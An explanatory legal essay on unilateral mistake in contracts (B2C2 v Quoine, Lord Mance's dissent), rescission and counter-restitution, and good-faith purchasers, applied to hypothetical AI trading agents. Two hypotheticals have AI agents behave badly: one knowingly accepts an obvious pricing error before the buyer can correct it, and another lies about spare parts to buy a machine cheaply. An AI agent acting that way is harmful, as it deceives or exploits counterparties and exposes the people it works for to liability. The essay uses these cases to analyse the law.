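Singapore law has two rules for a mistake by one side. The common-law rule, from the hare-skins case, makes a contract void if the other party actually knew of a mistake about its terms. The second rule comes from equity, a more flexible body of law that separate English courts originally developed. It makes the contract voidable if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably.

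Menon doubted that the customers had made a mistake about a term of the trades. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was a mistake about the background. He compared an English case from 2008, in which a company settled a claim over a ship's delay after its employee got the unloading date wrong. The other side noticed the error and said nothing, but the settlement was still binding because the date was not one of its terms. B2C2's position was stronger, since it had noticed nothing when the trades took place.

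Menon nevertheless went on to consider what B2C2 knew. Quoine argued that if the traders had met on an exchange floor just before the deal, B2C2 would obviously have realised that something was wrong. He called this scenario "wholly artificial" because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not reserved a right to check each trade first.

B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input. It could do only what its programmer, Boonen, had written it to do, so the judge assessed B2C2's state of mind by asking why Boonen had written it that way.

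Under the majority's test, a court asks two things about the programmer:

- Did he know, or should he have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer?
- Was he acting to take advantage of that mistake?

The programmer need not have foreseen the particular accident. The relevant period runs from when the program is written until the contract is made, and the knowledge of whoever is running the program also counts. If Boonen had learned on 18 April that Quoine's price feed was broken and had left his software running to profit from it, the court could have held that against B2C2. His email on 20 April didn't matter because it came after the contracts were made.

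Thorley cleared Boonen at trial, finding that he had mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought a sale at 10 bitcoin was unlikely and had not considered in any detail what might cause one. Thorley called the programming opportunistic but not sinister, though he found it the most troubling part of the case.

The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had criticised the trial judgment for expecting a programmer to know about a future mistake. They also warned against a rule that would let anyone who trades by algorithm escape the law of mistake altogether. Menon replied that the programmer need only have contemplated the type of mistake. That addresses the problem of a programmer who sets absurd prices as a trap, but it is much less effective against one who sets them without thinking, because he is not trying to take advantage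 of anybody.

### Why B2C2's windfall was not unjust enrichment

Quoine's remaining argument was that B2C2 would be unjustly enriched if it kept the bitcoin. Menon accepted that B2C2 had gained a great deal, but the contracts were valid, and a person who receives what a valid contract entitles him to is not unjustly enriched. For the same reason, a buyer who pays £58,000 for a £40,000 machine cannot reclaim the difference.

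A party that wants its property back must therefore first successfully challenge the contract. Because the majority found no ground for rescission, the court did not have to decide whether it could restore both sides to their original positions, though Quoine had more or less done so already.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance agreed with the majority about the exchange's terms and unjust enrichment, and that the customers had not been mistaken about a term in the usual sense. But he thought it wrong to ignore what everyone could see the next morning. He wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not agree to be bound by every obvious malfunction.

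He would have asked whether any reasonable trader on the exchange, knowing the circumstances, could have thought the trades were caused by anything other than a fundamental error. Boonen's email made that question easy to answer. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, so Boonen could see at once that nothing extraordinary had happened in the wider market.

On this approach, it does not matter that no human knew of the mistake when the programs made the contracts. Lord Mance objected that the majority's programmer test leaves out the state of the market at the time of the deal. In the hare-skins case, the seller's slip was obvious because the buyer knew the trade. When Boonen wrote the program, he could not have known what would happen on the exchange ten months later. The test therefore protected B2C2 unless Boonen had believed in advance that every possible sale at 10 bitcoin would be a mistake.

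### Why he chose equity

If the trades had been void at common law, B2C2 would never have had any right to the bitcoin, which could have caused problems for anyone who bought it from B2C2 overnight. Lord Mance gave the example of B2C2's program automatically reselling the bitcoin at a normal price to a good-faith purchaser. If the first sale was only voidable, a court could refuse to set it aside to protect the purchaser.

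Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had sold bitcoin equal to slightly under a third of the proceeds, on nine exchanges. B2C2 did not argue that these sales prevented rescission, so Lord Mance treated the error as one that Quoine could correct without harming B2C2 or anyone else.

That may have been a little generous to Quoine. Quoine deducted the proceeds from B2C2's account, which suggests that the software had sold other bitcoin that B2C2 held elsewhere. The reversal would then not have affected the buyers. But B2C2 had sold roughly 1,000 bitcoin to offset a gain that Quoine then took away, and if the price had risen overnight, B2C2 would have lost money buying them back. A court could presumably have made Quoine compensate B2C2 as a condition of rescission, but nobody asked for this.

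Lord Mance was not persuaded by the argument that Quoine had been careless, because most mistakes involve some carelessness and the same problem could arise without any, for example if a mouse ate through a cable. He was also not persuaded that Quoine should have written a better contract. People could also protect themselves by contract against misrepresentation or duress, he reasoned, yet the law still helps those who have not.

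He thought it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep the bitcoin once it knew about the error, even though B2C2 had done nothing improper to get it. He cited a case he had decided in England in 2004, where a car buyer kept a valuable registration number that the seller had left on the car by mistake. The buyer had to pay for the number because he could easily have given it back.

### Which approach is better?

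The majority's result is easier to defend than its test. Quoine caused the breakdown, drafted the term that made trades irreversible, and could have included a right to cancel. Traders also need to know when a trade is final, because their programs may act on it within seconds, as B2C2's did.

Lord Mance's test is easy to apply at 250 times the market price, but other cases would be harder. Earlier that evening, Pulsar had bought ether from other traders at prices between 0.05 and 1 bitcoin. A reasonable trader would probably suspect a breakdown at 1 bitcoin, 25 times the normal rate. At 0.05, only 25% above the normal rate, the same trader might just think that few people were selling. Courts would have to draw a line between those prices, and traders would not know in advance where it was.

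An English judge who preferred Lord Mance's dissent would face a further obstacle. Lord Mance relied on an equitable power to set aside a contract for one side's mistake, which Singapore's courts had already recognised. Menon read the English authorities as suggesting, on balance, that equity has no such power in England.

### Would either test work for a language model?

Thorley said the programs in the case had "no mind of their own" and compared them to a kitchen blender. He limited his ruling to deterministic programs. He expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". Menon also relied on the program being deterministic.

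Language models are usually not deterministic. A developer can remove much of the variation in their responses by changing the settings, but this would not solve the court's problem, because nobody would have chosen the particular response. Boonen could explain in the witness box why he had picked 10 bitcoin, but no programmer could give that kind of evidence about a price that a language model produced during a negotiation.

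Suppose the seller of the sealing machine tells its AI agent to get the best price it can. The buyer's agent should offer £41,000 but adds a zero and offers £410,000. The seller's agent accepts at once, and its log includes the sentence "This is probably an error, so accept before they correct it." Nobody at the seller reads the log until the next day.

It is hard to say who counts as the programmer here. The developer of the language model has never heard of either company. The seller wrote the instruction, but it was an ordinary one, not an attempt to exploit mistakes. If a court applied the majority's test literally, it would find that no human had the necessary knowledge, and the buyer would have to pay £410,000.

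The majority's reasoning leaves some ways to avoid this result. The knowledge of the person running the program counts, so the seller would probably lose if it had seen similar log entries before and left the agent running to profit. A court might also treat what the agent wrote in its log as the seller's knowledge, as it might treat a human employee's knowledge as the employer's. That would be a large step, since the log may not reliably show why the model accepted the offer, and a court that regards the agent as a mere tool would probably not take it.

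The buyer also has an argument that Pulsar lacked. Menon said that the parties were content to accept what their programs did, at least within the programmed parameters. If the buyer had set a limit of £45,000, an offer of £410,000 was well outside those parameters. The mistake also seems to be about the price, which is a basic term. But the buyer would still have to show that the seller knew about the mistake, or in equity ought to have known.

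Lord Mance's test is much simpler to apply to this sale. Anyone in the machinery trade who saw an offer of £410,000 for a £40,000 machine would recognise an error, and it would not matter how either model had produced its messages. Lord Mance wrote that the law had to adapt to artificial intelligence as well as to trading algorithms, although the case did not involve a language model.

But his test requires a normal price for comparison. Ether had a public price on many exchanges, but a sealing machine may have only a list price, and a custom software project may not even have that. The test would not help the company whose agent paid £58,000 despite a £45,000 limit, because a seller could easily believe that a customer was willing to pay that much.

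For language models, the majority's test also gives companies an incentive to know less about what their agents do. A company that gives its agent vague instructions and never reads the logs knows less that a court could hold against it than Boonen did. A judge who wants to avoid rewarding this can fairly say that the majority decided a case about deterministic programs.

### Should B2C2 get the bitcoin or money?

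After winning at trial, B2C2 asked for the bitcoin itself through specific performance, a court order making a party do what it promised. Thorley refused. The price of bitcoin was substantially higher in March 2019 than at the time of the trades, and Quoine would have suffered substantial hardship if it had to buy the coins at the new price. B2C2 was also a market maker rather than a long-term investor, and its software had started selling the proceeds immediately.

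B2C2 objected that bitcoin's price was too volatile for a court to calculate damages properly. The judge replied that courts were used to valuing volatile assets, and limited B2C2 to damages.

In a further judgment in May 2019, Thorley held that B2C2 could not recover twice for the same reversal, once for breach of contract and again for breach of trust. Both sides' draft orders gave the amount Quoine had deducted as 3,084.78582325 bitcoin. This is 0.25% less than the trades brought in, and the difference looks like a trading fee. In September, the court had still not assessed B2C2's loss, and Thorley recorded that the company was claiming an interim payment of about US$4 million.

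The Court of Appeal later rejected the trust claim. Quoine had not set aside particular coins for each customer, and Menon compared their balances to money in a bank account. B2C2 therefore had a contractual claim to what Quoine owed it, but could not identify any coins in Quoine's wallet as its own.

A similar dispute reached the English High Court in 2024 in *Southgate v Graham* (Trower, 2024). The claimant wanted an order enforcing an oral agreement about ether or, failing that, damages based on the ether's value at the date of judgment. When the claim was drafted, the 115.69 ether was worth about £323,000. The defendant, like Quoine, argued that specific performance would cause him hardship. If a court awards money in such a case, the valuation date determines who benefits from any rise in the price of the coins.

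## How exact must restoration be once the contract has been performed?

Quoine could put both sides of its trades back where they had started by reversing account entries. Most contracts are harder to undo once the parties have performed them. After five months in a factory, the sealing machine has worn, the packaging company has had the use of it, and the seller has had the use of £40,000. In the nineteenth century, whether the company could still rescind would have depended on which kind of court heard the case.

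### The strict rule at common law

A claimant in a common-law court had to return what he had received, in the same condition. The classic authority is *Clarke v Dickson* (1858). Clarke had bought shares in a mining partnership because its directors lied to him. By the time he found out, the partnership had become a limited company and was in liquidation. Mr Justice Crompton refused to let him have his money back because he was no longer "in a state to rescind", a phrase the judge coined in this case. Clarke had bought a share in a partnership and could no longer return it.

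Crompton compared Clarke to a butcher who buys live cattle, slaughters them and sells the meat, then discovers that the farmer cheated him and asks for the whole price back. The rule was less harsh than it sounds for victims of fraud, because they could still sue for damages, as Clarke could sue the directors. A buyer who had relied on an honest mistake could not sue for damages.

### What equity could do that the common law could not

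Courts of equity took a more flexible approach, which the House of Lords confirmed in *Erlanger v New Sombrero Phosphate* in 1878. A syndicate led by a banker, Baron Erlanger, had paid £55,000 for the lease of a Caribbean island with phosphate deposits. It then sold the lease for £110,000 to a company it had set up, without properly disclosing its profit. The House of Lords let the company rescind even though it had already mined phosphate and so could not return the island exactly as it had been.

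Lord Blackburn said that a court of equity grants rescission whenever it can do what is "practically just", even if it cannot restore the parties precisely to their positions before the contract. Ogilvie quotes the passage in *Doing “Practical Justice” for Duress in Contract Law*. It also explains why courts of equity differed from courts of law. A court of equity could not award damages, so if it refused rescission, the victim got nothing from it. However, it could order accounts of profits and make allowances for deterioration.

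An account of profits is a calculation of what a party has earned from the property, so that the court can make the party hand that sum over. An allowance is an amount the court adds or subtracts for other changes, such as wear or months of use. The phosphate company could therefore return the island and account for what it had made from the mine.

English courts have applied both bodies of law since the 1870s, and the equitable approach has largely prevailed.

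### A fruit shop that had closed

The fullest explanation of the flexible rule is in the High Court of Australia's *Alati v Kruger* (1955). Kruger bought a fruit business from Alati for £700 under a contract stating that average takings were £100 a week, though they had not reached £100 in any of the previous nine weeks. Kruger, who had never run such a business, took less than £45 in his first full week, and he sued for rescission 13 days after taking over. A supermarket was about to open across the road, and by the time of the trial takings had fallen as low as £7 a week. The trial judge found that Alati had made the statement fraudulently. Before the judge gave his final decision, Kruger closed the shop and left, and the landlords took back the premises.

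Kruger now had no lease, no functioning business and none of the original fruit. Alati argued that this was too much deterioration for rescission, and blamed Kruger's inexperience. Alati lost because the court asked whether restoration had been possible on the day Kruger sued. On that day, Kruger could still have transferred the lease back and paid for about £20 of stock, plus any amount by which occupying the premises was worth more than the rent he was paying the landlords. The business had declined, but through no fault of Kruger's. Under the strict rule, his occupation of the shop might have been enough to defeat his claim.

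Events after that day still mattered, because a court can refuse to help a claimant who behaves unfairly while the case is pending. The court might have refused to help Kruger if he had abandoned a valuable lease without giving Alati a chance to take it back. But Alati knew that the judge had found against him on the facts, and he neither offered to take the shop back nor asked the court to appoint a manager. The judges saw no reason why Kruger should keep "working for nothing" indefinitely.

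The trial judge had made repayment conditional on Kruger returning the lease and everything else he had bought, which was no longer possible. The High Court of Australia therefore changed the order to require Kruger to return only the fittings he still had. Alati had to repay the £700 with interest, less the value of the stock and the missing fittings at the date of the contract, and less an allowance for Kruger's use of the property.

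Mr Justice Fullagar warned in a separate judgment that a buyer who keeps the property after rescinding must take reasonable care of it, and that a court may make him pay for any loss he causes or even refuse rescission. If he offers it back on reasonable notice and the seller declines, the seller bears the risk. A company that rescinds its purchase of a sealing machine should therefore write to the seller at once offering to return it, and make sure that its scheduling software does not keep running the machine or send it for scrap.

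### A singer's management contract

A manager's work for a client cannot be returned. In *O'Sullivan v Management Agency and Music Limited* (1985), the singer Gilbert O'Sullivan had signed agreements early in his career with managers who had gained influence over him. The Court of Appeal set the agreements aside for undue influence, although nobody could undo the years of recording and promotion that had followed. The managers had to give up their profits, but the court allowed them reasonable pay for their work, including some profit.

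Lord Justice Fox thought courts should ask "what does the justice of the case require?", rather than whether the parties could return to their original positions. That test alone would give judges a great deal of freedom. Lord Justice Dunn was more specific, saying that the requirement of restoration does not apply with full rigour to parties in a fiduciary relationship, where one has a duty to put the other's interests first.

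An ordinary supplier has no such duty to its customer, so a company that rescinds a software maintenance contract may not be able to take the supplier's profits as O'Sullivan did. It would probably still have to pay for work it found useful, since even the managers who had abused their position received something for theirs.

### A used car

Salt, the buyer of the supposedly new sports car, lost his claim for rescission in the county court. The judge thought restoration was impossible because Salt had registered the car, too much time had passed, and there was no evidence from which to calculate its depreciation. According to CMS's *Court of Appeal clarifies when damages are recoverable in lieu of rescission*, the judge awarded him £3,250 in damages instead. An appeal judge reversed this and ordered Stratstone, the dealer, to take back the car and repay the price. Stratstone appealed to the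 Court of Appeal and lost.

The court held that registration had not altered the car itself. If registration prevented rescission, almost nobody who bought a new car could rescind. Salt's limited enjoyment of the car and its loss of value did not prevent rescission either, because a court can compensate for both with money.

Stratstone had to "assert and prove" that justice required compensation for depreciation. It had produced no evidence on this, so it received nothing. Who bears the burden of proof matters because a buyer often does not know what its car or machine would sell for second-hand, whereas a dealer can find out easily.

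If the seller proves depreciation, the court must decide who should bear it. Davies and Hare think that in principle the party who made the false statement should. That seems right for a fall in value from age or the market, which the buyer would have avoided if the seller had told the truth. It is less convincing for wear that the buyer caused while earning money with the asset. The simplest solution is to charge the buyer a fair rent, and nothing more unless the buyer was careless. A fair rent normally covers ordinary wear, so deducting for that wear as well would charge the buyer twice.

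### Does duress call for the strict rule?

Duress developed at common law, unlike undue influence, which came from equity. In *Halpern v Halpern*, the parties disagreed about whether a victim of duress must therefore satisfy the strict rule.

The case began as an inheritance dispute in an Orthodox Jewish family. As Ogilvie recounts it, the family took the dispute to a Beth Din, a rabbinical court, and then settled it by agreeing that one side would receive £2.4 million. The settlement required the parties to destroy or hand over all documents relating to it. When the claimants tried to enforce it, the defendants pleaded duress, alleging that a rabbi had insisted they either swear an oath that no observant Jew could swear or pay a £250,000 penalty. The claimants replied that they had destroyed the documents, as the settlement required, so nobody could restore the original position and the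 settlement had to stand.

The trial judge in *Halpern and Another v Halpern and others*, Nigel Teare QC, accepted this argument in 2006. He saw no good reason of "justice or logic" to excuse victims of duress from counter-restitution when victims of misrepresentation have to make it. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision the following year. It agreed that duress should not have its own rule, but concluded that the flexible standard should apply to it too. Lord Justice Carnwath gave the example of a householder pressured into overpaying for new roof tiles. He thought the remedy ought to be the same whether a lawyer called the pressure duress, undue influence or fraud.

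The Court of Appeal's answer is better, because under the strict rule a person who obtained a contract by threats could protect it by adding a clause requiring the victim to destroy something. But the court was ruling only on a preliminary question, before any judge had found the facts, and it did not explain how it would have valued the missing documents. They had no market price but may have been very important to the inheritance dispute. Ogilvie suggests that the family might have had to return to the Beth Din, or that a civil court might have awarded the claimants some money, and doubts that the outcome will ever be known.

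Lord Burrows, then a professor, called it "a nonsense" to describe counter-restitution as impossible, because a court can always value a benefit in money. The High Court quoted this remark with apparent approval in *Iya Patarkatsishvili & Anor v William Woodward-Fisher*. Burrows is right about a benefit such as a car, but it is hard to see how a court would value the benefit in *Halpern*.

### Must the victim get everything back?

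The 2025 case that quoted Burrows concerned a London house with moths in its walls. Iya Patarkatsishvili and her husband, Yevhen Hunyak, bought it for £32.5 million in May 2019. The seller, property developer William Woodward-Fisher, had said he knew of no vermin infestation, although he had read pest-control reports describing one in the woollen insulation. The buyers won rescission.

Woodward-Fisher argued that restitutio in integrum was impossible because he could not repay the price, but the High Court held that this was no defence. Rescission aims to restore both sides, but the only condition is that the claimant can restore the defendant. A claimant may choose to risk getting back less than it paid. The judge let Woodward-Fisher take the house back before repaying the price, so that he could sell it, and gave the buyers a lien, a right to be paid from the proceeds. The judge found no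 earlier case with quite that order, but saw nothing unjust in it.

Woodward-Fisher also complained that the buyers had altered the interior and that the house was in worse condition. The valuers agreed that its value had not changed. The judge said that if it had, he would have adjusted the price rather than refused rescission. For the same reasons, the seller of the sealing machine cannot defeat the packaging company's claim by showing that it has spent the £40,000 or that the machine now has some scratches.

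The judge reduced the price by the house's rental value, £21,000 a week, for the whole period. He returned part of this to the buyers as damages, awarding them 25% of the rental value for the first eleven months, when they were living with the moths, all of it for the four months when builders were stripping out the insulation, and 7.5% from August 2020. They also recovered the £272,248 they had paid the builders. The Independent reported that the deduction for use of the house totalled about £6 million and the damages about £4 million, mostly for stamp duty.

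### What would the seller of the sealing machine have to pay?

Suppose the packaging company's agent bought the machine for £40,000 because the seller's agent said it was new, and the technician first opened the casing five months later. The company then rescinds immediately. The figures below are invented, but the calculation follows the same steps as in the moth case.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
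| Purchase price | £40,000 |
| Less five months' use at £600 a month | −£3,000 |
| Price less value of use | £37,000 |
| Simple interest on £37,000 at 6% a year for five months | +£925 |
| Necessary repairs | +£1,500 |
| **Seller pays** | **£39,425** |

The company also returns the machine.

The £600 is the monthly rent for a four-year-old machine with a worn motor, which is what the company had. In the moth case, the judge charged the full rent for a sound house and compensated the buyers separately for the moths. That approach works if the seller is liable for damages, as a fraudulent seller is. If the seller's mistake was honest and reasonable, the company may have no claim for damages, and a rent based on a new machine would overcharge it.

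Interest runs on the £37,000 because the buyers in the moth case received interest only on the net sum. The judge refused compound interest and was inclined to set the rate by inflation, since the purpose was to restore the buyers' 2019 spending power.

The company paid £1,500 to replace a bearing that failed in the second month. The buyers in the moth case recovered their repair costs as damages for fraud, and in England a careless misstatement can also lead to damages. If the misstatement was an honest and reasonable mistake, the company would have to ask for an allowance instead. It could argue that the seller is getting back a machine with a new bearing and should not get the bearing for free. The company would probably have to pay for oil and cleaning itself, as part of the cost of using the machine.

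Now suppose that the machine sent overheating warnings for a week, the company's maintenance software did not act on them, and the motor burned out, reducing the machine's value by £12,000. If the court finds that the company was careless, it can deduct that amount, and the seller pays £27,425. The deduction would be hard to justify if the motor had burned out because of the wear that the seller concealed. The company also should not pay if the machine had lost the same £12,000 because the manufacturer brought out a better model.

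The seller must also prove its deductions. If it brought no evidence of what such a machine rents for, the court could follow *Salt* and deduct nothing for use. Interest would then run on the full £40,000, and the seller would owe £42,500.

### Goods, computing time, travel and data

The sealing machine is an easy case because the company still has it, but much of what agents buy is gone within minutes of delivery. A company can return spare parts that are still in their boxes. If it has used packaging film, it can only pay for it, as Kruger had to pay for the fruit. It should pay the film's market value at the date of the contract, which may be less than the price if the seller lied about the quality.

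Computing time rented by the hour from a data centre is partly returnable. Suppose a company's agent pays £9,000 for 3,000 hours at £3 an hour because the seller's agent says they are on the latest chips. The chips turn out to be an older kind that rents for £2 an hour, and the agent has already used 2,000 hours. The company can give up the remaining 1,000 hours. It has received £4,000 worth of computing, so the seller repays £5,000 plus interest. The £2 rate should already reflect any extra time the work took on the older chips.

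Travel is similar, except that the unused part loses its value on a fixed date. If a guest books five nights because a hotel falsely advertises a swimming pool, and leaves after two, the guest has to pay what two nights without a pool are worth. The hotel may be unable to fill the room for the other three nights, but it bears that loss because it caused the problem and the guest received no benefit from those nights. It would be harder to make the hotel bear the loss if the guest were escaping the contract because of a mistake the hotel had not caused.

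Data is the hardest of these purchases to reverse, because a buyer can return a file and keep a perfect copy. A court could order the company to delete every copy and confirm on oath that it had done so. It could also value the company's use of the data at the price of a licence for the same period.

Payment for use does not restore the seller if the data's value depended on secrecy. If the buyer's agent has already sent a confidential customer list to three other companies, deleting the buyer's own copy achieves very little. If the agent deleted the data after analysing it, as the contract required, the buyer has nothing left to return. *Halpern* suggests that a court should not treat this as an automatic bar, particularly if the seller has kept the original.

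Software agents may make these valuations easier to prove. Stratstone had no evidence about the depreciation of Salt's car, but a computing provider normally records every hour it supplies, and a data seller may be able to show which files the agent downloaded.

### When one agent makes several linked contracts

An agent that buys a sealing machine may also buy film to fit it, a service plan and insurance, all from different companies within the same minute. If the company it acts for rescinds the purchase of the machine, that company has to work out which of the other deals to include in the account.

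The closest English authority is *School Facility Management v Governing Body of Christ the King College*, a 2021 Court of Appeal case about a school building. The contract was void rather than voidable, but the college and the companies suing it still had to account for what they had received. Salzedo's *The counter-restitution principle defined* quotes Lord Justice Popplewell's test, under which a claimant must give credit for benefits "sufficiently closely connected" with what it gave the defendant for justice to require that credit.

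The college had paid to hire the building and kept using it after the payments stopped. It wanted to deduct its earlier overpayments from the value of this later use. As Allen & Overy's *no restitution voucher to redeem for earlier overpayments* explains, the court refused because the overpayments had no relevant connection to the later use. By the same reasoning, a company that paid too much for a different machine in January cannot deduct the excess from what it owes for using this one.

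Suppose the packaging company also bought a service plan from the seller of the machine, with £2,000 off the plan for buying both. If the company returns the machine but keeps the plan for its other equipment, the seller has a good argument for getting the £2,000 back. If the false description of the machine also persuaded the company's agent to buy the plan, the company might prefer to rescind the plan too. It would then have to pay for any service visits it had already received.

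The film supplier said nothing false, so its contract with the company stands, and the company may be left with £5,000 of film that fits no other machine. The company could claim this loss as damages from the machine seller if the seller was fraudulent or careless, but it cannot make the film supplier undo the sale.

The number of contracts also affects what the company can rescind. English law generally doesn't let a party rescind the bad part of a contract and keep the rest. If an agent agrees to buy 60 monthly deliveries of computing time under one contract, the company must undo all of them or none. If the agent places 60 separate orders, the company can keep the ones it likes, but it needs a ground for rescinding each of the others. A false statement about the chips, made in the seller's first message, may well have influenced the first order, but it is much less likely to have influenced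 the fortieth if the agent had downloaded an accurate specification by then.

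## What happens when a third party has acquired rights?

The packaging company could rescind its purchase of the sealing machine because it still had the machine and could return it. Sometimes the party that should return the asset has already sold it. If the new buyer bought it in good faith, the original owner generally cannot get it back and has to claim money from the party it dealt with.

When A sells an asset to B under a contract that is voidable, for example because B lied, B becomes the owner but A can still rescind. If B resells the asset to C, and C pays before A rescinds, in good faith and without notice of the flaw, C keeps it. If A rescinds first, ownership returns to A, and B has no title to pass to C.

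For goods, the English rule is section 23 of the Sale of Goods Act 1979 (*Part III Effects of the Contract*). It is an exception to section 21, under which a buyer normally gets no better title than the seller had. The American equivalent is section 2-403 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute on commercial law, set out in the West Virginia Legislature's *Power to transfer; good faith purchase of goods*. Under both rules, C can pass good title to later buyers.

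### If the first contract was void

B never becomes the owner under a void contract, so B usually has no ownership to pass on to C. C must return the asset or pay A its value, even if C bought it honestly.

The Law Gazette's *Shogun Finance Ltd v Hudson* reports that a fraudster at a car dealership produced a stolen driving licence and signed a hire-purchase agreement in the licence holder's name. The finance company checked the licence holder's credit and approved the deal. The fraudster then sold the car to Norman Hudson and disappeared. In *Shogun Finance Ltd v Hudson* (2003), a majority of the House of Lords held that Hudson had no title to the car because the written agreement was with the licence holder, not the fraudster.

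Lord Nicholls dissented, comparing two Victorian frauds. In one, a crook ordered wire on letterhead that made his business look large and prosperous. That contract was voidable, so the manufacturer could not recover the wire from the person who bought it from the crook. In the other, *Cundy v Lindsay*, Blenkarn ordered handkerchiefs while posing as a respectable firm named Blenkiron. That contract was void, so Cundy, who had innocently bought the handkerchiefs from Blenkarn, had to pay the manufacturer for them. Lord Nicholls found the distinction unconvincing because both crooks were simply lying about whether they could pay.

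The English distinction between void and voidable contracts works even less well between AI agents. If a purchasing agent gives a seller false financial accounts for its own company, the contract is voidable and a later buyer can get good title. If the agent copies a reputable manufacturer's name and credentials, an English court may find the contract void, and the later buyer may get no title. The later buyer has no way of knowing which lie the agent told. Section 2-403 of the US Uniform Commercial Code avoids this problem where the first seller has delivered the goods, because the company that bought them can then pass good title even if it deceived the seller about its identity.

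Pricing errors can have the same effect. If A's agent offers a £40,000 machine for £4,000 and B accepts, knowing that this is a mistake, the contract is void in England. Someone who later buys the machine from B for the full £40,000 gets no title to it. Lord Mance wanted to avoid this kind of result when he treated the cryptocurrency trades as voidable.

### How does A rescind if B has disappeared?

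The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *Car & Universal Finance Company Ltd v Caldwell* (1963). On 12 January 1960, Caldwell let a man named Norris take his Jaguar in return for £10 in cash and a cheque for £965. When the bank opened the next morning, Caldwell learned that the cheque was worthless. He went straight to the police and got the Automobile Association to help look for the car. Norris had vanished, and that day he sold the Jaguar to a dealer, Motobella, which had notice of the flaw in his title. On 15 January, Motobella sold it to a finance company that knew nothing about the fraud.

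If Caldwell had rescinded before 15 January, the car was his. But he had not told Norris, and normally a party must tell the other side or take the goods back. The judges made an exception for cases where a fraudster deliberately makes himself impossible to find. Caldwell had done everything he could on 13 January, so he had rescinded that day. Motobella had bought the car with notice, so its purchase did not prevent him from rescinding, and it had no title to sell two days later.

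The exception is narrow. The judges left open what happens if B made an honest mistake and A cannot find B, and Lord Justice Sellers doubted that anyone could rescind silently when communication was possible. A can probably rely on *Caldwell* if a dealer's agent closes its account minutes after a fraud, but should keep trying other addresses if the dealer's mail server is down for maintenance.

Swadling argues in *The Proprietary Consequences of Fraud* (2024) that the case was wrongly decided and that only a court can undo a transfer. He says that somebody has to decide whether A has affirmed the contract and what A must give back, and that A is hardly the right person to do it. If he is right, C wins whenever the resale comes before a court order, however quickly A complains. But his view would require courts to abandon a line of authority that he traces to *Load v Green* (1846). A judge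 can also always review A's decision afterwards.

### A resale after six seconds

Suppose the packaging company now wants to sell a spare labelling machine worth £30,000. The machine is in an independent warehouse, which uses software to record each sale and then holds the machine for the new owner. At 11.40 pm, a dealer's AI agent tells the company's selling agent that the manufacturer no longer makes spare parts for this model. This is false, but the selling agent lowers its price and accepts £8,000. Six seconds later, the dealer's agent resells the machine to a bakery, whose agent pays £33,000.

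At 8.30 the next morning, the company's sales manager reads the exchange, checks with the manufacturer and discovers the lie. She emails the dealer to rescind at 8.35, but the bakery keeps the machine because it bought it almost nine hours earlier. Caldwell's car, by contrast, took three days to reach an innocent buyer.

The result changes if the events happen in a different order:

| What happened | Probable owner in England |
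|---|---|
| The dealer resells to the bakery at 11.40 pm, and the company rescinds at 8.35 am | The bakery |
| The company rescinds at 8.35 am, and the dealer resells to the bakery at 9.10 am | The company, unless section 25 protects the bakery |
| The first sale was void | The company, whenever the resale took place |

Section 25 of the Sale of Goods Act applies when a buyer who has possession of goods with the seller's consent delivers them to someone who takes them in good faith and without notice of the seller's rights. The law can then treat the delivery as though the seller had entrusted the goods to a commercial agent. The dealer obtained possession with the company's consent, through the warehouse, so the bakery could argue that it acquired the machine at 9.10 even though the company rescinded at 8.35. The sales manager should contact the dealer and also ask the warehouse to block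 further transfers.

The company could also have software check the dealer's statements and send a notice of rescission automatically. In this case, even a one-minute check would have been too slow. It would be safer to agree that ownership passes only after a person has reviewed the sale, and to tell the warehouse not to change its records before then.

### Can a program buy in good faith?

Under the 1979 Act, people act in good faith if they act honestly, even if they are careless. In *Caldwell*, everyone accepted that the finance company had bought the Jaguar in good faith, although it had apparently never seen the car and had supposedly hired it out to a man who may not have existed.

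The trial judge, Lord Denning, had nevertheless found that the finance company had notice, because he regarded Motobella as the company's agent for checking the title. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Motobella was selling its own car, and one judge thought it a contradiction to call a seller the buyer's agent. By the same reasoning, the bakery does not acquire the dealer's knowledge just because both use AI agents from the same supplier.

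A court would probably ask what the bakery's staff knew and what information had reached the bakery's agent, since it makes little sense to ask whether the agent itself was honest. Suppose the dealer's agent sent its entire correspondence with the packaging company as proof of ownership, and the bakery's agent also had the manufacturer's current parts catalogue. A careful person who compared the two would have spotted the lie, but nobody had told the agent to compare them. That looks more like carelessness than notice. A message in the same file saying "we have rescinded this sale" would be very different, because the agent wouldn't need to compare it with anything else to discover the problem.

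The UCC has a more detailed rule for organisations, which appears in the New York version published by the State Senate. Notice takes effect when it comes to the attention of "the individual conducting that transaction", or when it would have come to their attention if the organisation had exercised due diligence. Due diligence means having reasonable routines for passing on significant information, and reasonably complying with them.

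If two programs make the deal, there may be no such individual, so the bakery's routines matter more. Suppose the packaging company emails the bakery's accounts office at 9.00 to warn it about the dealer, and the bakery's agent buys the machine at 9.10. An accounts clerk would have very little time to find and warn a human buyer in those ten minutes. But if the bakery already has software that reads incoming mail and can stop purchases within a second, the packaging company can argue that a reasonable routine would have stopped this one.

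### What can A still claim from B?

The bakery's good title does not let the dealer off. As Hall Ellis notes, a court is likely to award damages when a good-faith purchaser has the asset. The packaging company might claim any of these sums:

- **The machine's value:** £30,000, less the £8,000 the dealer paid, leaves £22,000.
- **The proceeds of the resale:** £33,000, less the same £8,000, leaves £25,000.
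- **Damages for the false statement:** these would start at £22,000 and could include further losses, such as the cost of hiring a replacement. The company would normally have to show fraud or carelessness.

It cannot collect all three, since they largely compensate it for the same loss.

Here the proceeds are worth only £3,000 more to the company than the value, but the difference could be much larger if the dealer were insolvent. With an ordinary claim for £22,000, the company would share what is left with the other unsecured creditors and might receive £2,200. If the law treats the £33,000 as belonging to the company in some sense, the company can take its £25,000 before those creditors are paid. To do so, it has to trace the money by showing what the dealer received for the machine and what became of it. If the dealer's agent spent the £33,000 on packaging film a minute later, the company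 could try to claim the film. Agents' logs should make such chains of transactions easier to follow, though agents may also make the chains much longer.

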